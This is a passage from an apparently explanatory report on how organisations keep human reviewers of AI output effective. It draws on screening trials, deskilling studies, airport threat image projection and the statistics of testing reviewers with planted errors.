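With c at 50% and f at 1%, the pair catches 75% of errors but wrongly changes almost 2% of correct outputs. Whether this is an improvement depends on the AI:

| AI error rate | Wrong per 1,000 outputs with one reviewer | With two, accepting either's change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5 | 31.4 |
| 1% | 14.9 | 22.2 |

With the more accurate AI, the second reviewer does more harm than good unless someone examines the disagreements before any change takes effect, which is the purpose of the discussion in screening.

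The calculation also assumes that the reviewers miss different errors. If half of the AI's errors are obvious to everyone and the other half are invisible, ten reviewers catch no more than one does. Two people who have just read the same persuasive AI answer are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A second review would probably catch more errors if the organization hid the first reviewer's verdict, and perhaps the AI's, from the second reviewer.

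### The Swedish screening trial

Double reading is expensive, and the MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could replace much of it. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

The higher detection rate reported earlier in the trial could be misleading by itself. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and a screening program can find more slow-growing cancers while still missing dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers and colleagues published those results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

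| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial was designed to test whether AI support was noticeably worse than double reading on interval cancers, and it found that it was not. The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with double reading could easily be chance, so the trial did not show that AI support was better. Still, matching double reading with far fewer readings is a strong result, especially from a large randomized trial.

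For staffing, the Swedish breast screening trial suggests that a second reader helps most on the cases that good software ranks as risky. But if the software scores a dangerous case too low, only one reader examines it, and that reader also sees the reassuring score. In the trial, this did not happen often enough to cancel out the benefits. A bank that wants to do the same with loan applications would have to test its own software, and it may never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

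### Caseloads, breaks and rotation

Caseload limits are easy to justify when reviewers clearly lack the time to check, as the Cigna doctors did. In less extreme cases, the time a proper check takes is a starting point for setting a limit.

Suppose a check takes four minutes and a reviewer can spend six hours a day checking. Each reviewer can then check 90 cases a day, so an organization with 900 cases a day needs ten reviewers. If it has only three, it can give every case 72 seconds or check 270 cases properly. If a proper check catches 80% of errors, checking 270 cases at random catches 24% of all errors. Giving every case 72 seconds is better if it catches more than that. If the organization can tell which cases are risky, it could choose the 270 by risk and catch more than 24%, so the 72-second checks would have to catch more too.

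There is little direct evidence on where to set such a limit. In the small study of baggage screeners mentioned earlier, performance declined over time only when bags came quickly, which supports controlling the pace as well as the total.

The evidence that breaks help is weaker than their reputation suggests, at least for work like this. EU aviation security rules normally let baggage screeners view a continuous stream of images for no more than 20 minutes, followed by at least ten minutes of something else. This is reasonable, given that detection declines over time in laboratory vigilance tasks. But it did not decline over long batches in the English mammogram data, though it apparently did in the Norwegian data.

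A randomized trial in English breast screening also tested a way of scheduling around fatigue. Two readers normally go through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same women. In the trial, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published in 2016 and which covered almost 1.2 million women, the second reader of some batches worked in the opposite order. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. Reversing the order made no practical difference, perhaps because fatigue was causing readers to miss few cancers.

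The case for letting reviewers do one task at a time is stronger. In flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues, people missed many failures only when they had other tasks to do, much like someone who reviews AI output while answering the phone. An employer could have the same person review for an hour and then take calls for an hour. This rotation costs nothing, though the experiments didn't test it in an office.

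### Giving the task back for a while

Rotation can also mean alternating between supervising a task and doing it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of a three-task flight simulation with automated engine monitoring, similar to the simulations described earlier.

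All groups detected failures poorly for the first 40 minutes. In one group, everybody then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another, only participants who had been missing too many failures did this. The comparison groups had automation throughout. The first two groups detected significantly more failures after the manual period than before it.

This measure is attractive because it takes only ten minutes out of 90 and an organization can reserve it for people who need it. But the experiment followed participants for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it can't show how often they would need another. It also can't show whether doing the task manually reminded people what to look for or just broke the monotony.

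Organizations could give reviewers some cases without the AI's answer. A radiologist, for example, might read one batch of scans a day unaided. Unlike an instruction to verify the AI's answers, this doesn't depend on the radiologist remembering to doubt them, because there is no answer to accept. But if the AI is more accurate than the radiologist, patients in that batch may get worse care unless the AI checks the readings afterwards.

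### Do reviewers lose the skill?

Occasional unaided work might also preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. In their first space-capsule experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested for such losses by having students manage faults by hand before and after a period with an aid. For some students the aid only diagnosed the fault, for others it also listed what to do, and for others it carried out the repair steps too.

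Students who still carried out the steps themselves got better at stabilizing the system by hand, while those whose aid carried out the steps for them showed no comparable improvement. But all the groups kept improving at diagnosing faults, even though every aid offered a diagnosis, probably because the students had to check each diagnosis against the readings and so kept practicing. If that is right, serious checking helps maintain a reviewer's judgment, and the people at risk are those who only click "accept". However, the experiment lasted only hours, so its results may not hold over the years that Bainbridge was writing about.

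*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, is the most discussed evidence from real work. Four Polish centers introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. In the later period, the doctors used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

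| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, detection fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. If this was because the doctors lost skill, they lost it remarkably fast for people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

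The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes between the periods could explain the drop. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but could not rule out others. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find less with or without AI.

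The last row of the table supports this objection. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although such software usually raises detection in trials. Lost skill could explain this if the AI only partly made up for it. But a heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

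The drop may also reflect habit rather than lost ability. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen might search less actively when the AI is off, then recover after a few weeks. Researchers would have to test the same doctors repeatedly after removing the AI to find out. A hospital might be able to restore a habit with a short reminder, but it would need to retrain doctors who had lost the skill.

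The Polish study is a good reason to monitor how well people perform without AI, but it is weak evidence of how quickly their skills decline. It also provides little evidence about trainees who have used AI from the first day, because a before-and-after comparison can't show what they failed to learn.

### Strength of the evidence for each measure

The measures are ordered by how well the evidence supports them for people who review AI output. Only a few of the studies are about these reviewers.

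| Measure | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to decide which cases get a second reader | Strong in breast screening: a randomized trial with 105,934 women | Depends on the software's ranking; other fields need their own trials |
| Independent double reading | Moderate: Norwegian screening data | Doubles the work; helps less if both readers make the same mistakes |
| Practice with the system's own failures | Moderate: three laboratory experiments, including those by Bahner and colleagues and Manzey and colleagues | Protects mainly against the kind of failure practiced, and may fade |
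| Keeping other tasks away from reviewers | Moderate: flight simulations | No direct test with AI review |
| Returning the task to people for short periods | Limited: one flight simulation | Benefit followed for less than an hour |
| Accountability for accuracy | Mixed: helped students but not professional pilots | May work only by making the goal clear; can encourage deference if only overrides need a reason |
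| Breaks and changes to the order of cases | Mixed for time on task; no benefit from reversing the order in English screening | The need varies with the task |
| Caseload limits | Little direct evidence, but checking is impossible without enough time | Nobody has established a general limit |
| Regular unaided work to preserve skills | Weak: the Polish study suggests a loss but did not test a remedy | Unaided cases may get worse decisions |
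| Briefings about automation bias | Weak: fewer commission errors among students, no effect on pilots | No effect on omission errors |
| Prompts to verify | No benefit found among students or pilots | People can ignore them |
| A second person sharing the same task | No benefit found among students | Each may leave the checking to the other |

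## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are still judging?

An organisation that adopts any of these measures will want to know whether its reviewers now catch more errors. It usually already has acceptance rates, override counts and staff surveys, but these can look excellent even when nobody is checking anything.

### Why the usual figures mislead

A manager who sees only acceptance rates can't tell whether reviewers are still judging. Suppose an AI gets 20 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, and two reviewers each accept 98% of what they see. One finds and corrects all 20 errors. The other reads nothing and changes 20 outputs at random. On average, the second reviewer corrects fewer than one error and spoils more than 19 correct outputs, leaving about 39 of the 1,000 wrong. A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have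 stopped reading.

The acceptance rate is more useful if the organization knows the AI's error rate from another source, such as an audit. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so:

catch rate ≤ (1 − acceptance rate) / AI's error rate

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers accept 98% of its outputs, they catch at most 40% of its errors. But if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers with the same acceptance rate could be catching anywhere from none to all of its errors.

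Rewarding reviewers for overrides makes things worse. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who must override 5% of its outputs to look vigilant has to change at least 30 correct outputs in every 1,000. Some of those changes will be harmless rewording, but they all take time.

Reviewers' own reports aren't much better. Pilots in the engine-fire study remembered signs that had never appeared, and students in the space-capsule experiment kept checking thoroughly even as their trust in the aid returned. In the eardrum experiment, Hedman and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Participants were less confident about the three photographs with wrong advice than about the others, so the ratings did reflect difficulty. But average confidence on those three was 3.2 both with and without the AI, even though the advice made participants much less accurate.

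### Cases with known answers

An organization can measure the catch rate and the wrongful override rate only on cases where somebody knows the right answer. In the eardrum experiment, a panel of three doctors had settled the diagnoses, and participants had already answered once without the AI. The table shows the results for each combination.

| Participant without AI | AI | Number of times | Participant right in the end |
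|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3,132 | 91% |
| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | 51% |
| Right | Wrong | 322 | 46% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | 10% |

When the AI was wrong, participants ended up right 192 times out of 777, a catch rate of 25%. When it was right, they ended up wrong 1,030 times out of 4,662, a wrongful override rate of 22%. (The published averages imply about 17%, so this second figure is approximate.)

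The reviewers caught only 25% of the AI's errors, but the same people working alone were right on only 41% of those cases, so they would have missed most of the errors anyway. The low catch rate is therefore not enough to show severe automation bias. The reviewers probably needed more practice assessing eardrums at least as much as they needed warnings about AI. An organization can distinguish automation bias from lack of skill only if its reviewers do some comparable cases without the AI's answer.

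Counting how often reviewers change their first answer can overstate the AI's influence. In the top row, where both the participant and the AI had been right, the participant still ended up wrong in 9% of cases. The AI's top suggestion can't have caused these errors, so the participants were presumably guessing on one of the two occasions. Some of the switches in the other rows must have the same cause. The count also means little unless the correct answers are known, since switching to the AI's answer is a good idea when the AI is right.

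The right comparison also depends on what the review is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a person taking over when an AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either could alone. The catch rate measures only error detection. To test for better joint results, the organisation also has to compare final decisions with the AI's answers. To test whether people can take over, it would probably need a drill in which the AI stops working.

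### What activity logs can show

Review software can log which evidence a reviewer opened before accepting an output. The log is useful only if someone has first worked out which evidence a proper check of each kind of case requires, as Bahner and colleagues did for faults in the space capsule. Checking a contract summary, for example, might require opening the clause behind each deadline.

Logs are good for finding missing checks, since a reviewer who accepted the summary without opening those clauses did not verify it. They are poor evidence that someone checked well. A reviewer may open all the clauses and still not take them in, like some of the space-capsule students, and reviewers who know about the log can click through the evidence without reading it.

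Time per case has similar limits. Reviewers who decide as quickly as the Cigna doctors can't be properly checking each case, but taking longer is little proof that they are. Speeding up isn't always a bad sign either, since the English mammogram readers got faster without finding a smaller share of cancers.

Checking whether a reviewer slows down when something is wrong may be more informative. Only the students who caught the wrong diagnosis in the space capsule slowed down. An organisation could compare how long each reviewer spends on outputs with known errors and on similar correct ones, though this idea comes from a single experiment with students.

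### Fake weapons in real luggage

Ordinary work provides few AI errors that an organisation already knows about, so it may have to plant some. Many airports have long tested screeners in a similar way with threat image projection (TIP). The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff examine the bag.

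Airports use TIP partly to make targets less rare and to give screeners feedback, which they would otherwise almost never get. It also gives each screener a hit rate, the equivalent of a catch rate. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training and pass a test before they return to the job, so it matters whether the hit rate reflects how well they spot targets.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million threat image projections (TIP) shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners with higher TIP hit rates also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For a screener with an average chance of passing, a TIP score one standard deviation higher corresponds to finding about 85% of the real items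 instead of 79%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so the link may not hold everywhere.

TIP scores are therefore reasonable for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real weapons the screeners would find. Screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones in the covert tests. Results also depend heavily on how hard the items are to detect. The model fitted by Buser and colleagues implies that at one type of checkpoint, an average screener would find a gun about 82% of the time in the easiest covert tests and 35% of the time in the hardest. A reviewer's 80% catch rate on planted errors is likewise difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the errors were to find.

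One reason for the high scores is that many of the fake images look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because of a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would hide a weapon that way. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items inside bags. Unrealistic images could teach screeners to look for clumsy fakes instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider TIP useful because most of the images looked realistic.

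Screeners may also come to recognize the fakes. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two collections of about 1,000 images and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average screener saw about 1,650 projections in four years. Hit rates rose over those years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

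TIP might also make screeners trust bags too much. If the only weapons they see are projected ones, they may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected weapon. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing covert tests alongside TIP.

Even a good test is useful only if the organisation collects the results. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that some American airports had not submitted required data from Threat Image Projection (TIP), which tests whether screeners detect prohibited items. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had also concluded that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programs were unreliable. GAO recommended that the TSA collect complete TIP results from every airport, and the TSA has since arranged to do so.

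### Planted errors change the job

Neither TIP study compared screeners working with and without TIP, so the studies can't show whether it improves detection. Laboratory research suggests that planting many targets makes people report targets more often, whether or not one is present. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, students searched for simulated tumors, which appeared in 4% of the images. Adding images with planted tumors raised that share to 44%. The students knew about the planted tumors and got feedback on them.

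The students probably found more of the tumors in the real test images than under the ordinary system of two readers per image. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and the students were no better at telling tumors from the background. The effect is presumably much smaller at the 1% to 4% that airports use.

Something similar could happen with AI review. If an AI makes one error for every 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants ten more, reviewers see 11 times as many errors as the AI makes. They may read more carefully as a result, but they may also conclude that the AI is unreliable and start changing correct outputs, so the organisation should track those changes too. A catch rate measured while reviewers expect planted errors may not hold after the planting stops.

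Short bursts of practice are an alternative. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most laboratory remedies for missing rare targets failed, but that a burst of frequent targets with full feedback helped, and that some evidence from airport screeners supports this. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the benefit fades within a few dozen images.

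Planted errors also have to resemble the real errors reviewers need to catch. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles didn't help them find rare guns. Planting wrong dates in contract summaries may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a missing clause.

### Planting errors in AI output

Researchers now often test people who review AI by planting errors. Examples include the flawed recommendations given to physicians in Pakistan and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of human approval. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in a corrupted research paper written by AI agents. Four of them could use an AI agent built for auditing.

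Groups of four can reveal only very large differences. The experiment is also harder to score than tests of airport screeners, who press a button. These reviewers described problems in their own words, so someone has to decide whether a vague complaint about the statistics counts as finding the planted error.

For everyday work, there is more advice than evidence on how to test reviewers. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers notice, and share the results anonymously with the team. The article doesn't mention any bank that has tried this. Because the results are anonymous, reviewers have less reason to game the test than screeners do under the EU's rules, but the results don't show who needs help.

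Convincing errors in text are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the AI found nearly all of them, and making better ones often meant deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. Deleting text should suit tests of people, who also tend to overlook what is missing.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* uses a design that an employer could copy. The errors inserted into papers came in subtle, clear and blatant versions, with only about four in each altered copy, and the reviewers also saw a clean copy. Varying how obvious the errors are would show whether a person catches only the blatant ones, and clean copies would show whether the person overrides correct outputs. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms at the airport they studied, because screeners also reject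 many bags for legitimate reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

An employer also has to make sure that no planted error takes effect. If a reviewer accepts a patient summary with a planted wrong dose, the software must restore the correct dose before anyone uses the summary.

The alternative to planting errors is to have an expert recheck a sample of accepted and changed outputs for real ones. Real errors are sure to be realistic, but if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the expert has to recheck about 2,000 outputs to find 20 errors. It may be best to recheck a modest number of outputs and model the planted errors on the real ones found.

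### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. The obvious estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but a somewhat better or worse reviewer could easily have got the same score. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

| Planted errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
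| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

If reviewers catch a proportion c of n errors, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96·√(c(1 − c)/n) to either side of c, so halving its width takes four times as many errors.

Twenty errors are too few to support decisions about individual reviewers. Suppose an employer retrains everyone who catches fewer than 12 of 20. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% would fail about one time in nine, and one whose true rate is 50% would pass about one time in four. The scores of two reviewers with the same true rate of 70% would differ by three or more errors about 40% of the time.

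Buser and colleagues approached the same problem through reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of luck. They found that a standard formula predicted well how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability:

r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

On average, a screener needed 125 projections for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. By the same formula, 20 projections would give a reliability of about 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation in scores would be luck. The numbers would differ for people reviewing AI outputs, depending on how much they vary in skill. A reviewer who checks 300 outputs per shift, 1% of them with planted errors, would need about 71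 shifts to see 214 planted errors.

A small team can still learn something useful from a few planted errors, because the most urgent question is whether anyone has stopped checking altogether. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would miss five in a row only about once in 400 tries. Five misses in a row are therefore a good reason to investigate, provided the errors weren't unusually hard to spot.

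A small sample may also be enough to decide whether review is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers spoil 1% of its correct answers, the break-even catch rate is 19%, well below the bottom of the interval for catching 14 out of 20. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the break-even rate rises to 99%, and hardly any team could run enough tests to show that its reviewers exceed it.

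Teams can also pool their results, so that five reviewers with 20 planted errors each produce 100 results. But the average can hide a reviewer who catches nothing. And if everyone gets the same 20 errors, the results show less about how well the team would catch other errors than if all 100 were different.

Rare, severe errors are the hardest to test for. If three of the 20 planted errors were severe and the reviewer caught all three, the true catch rate for severe errors could still be as low as 29%. To be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 95% of severe errors, an organisation would need to see them catch 59 in a row, or 299 in a row for a catch rate of at least 99%. An AI that makes one such error a year won't produce enough of them for this test. The organisation can plant the errors itself, but only kinds that somebody has already thought of.
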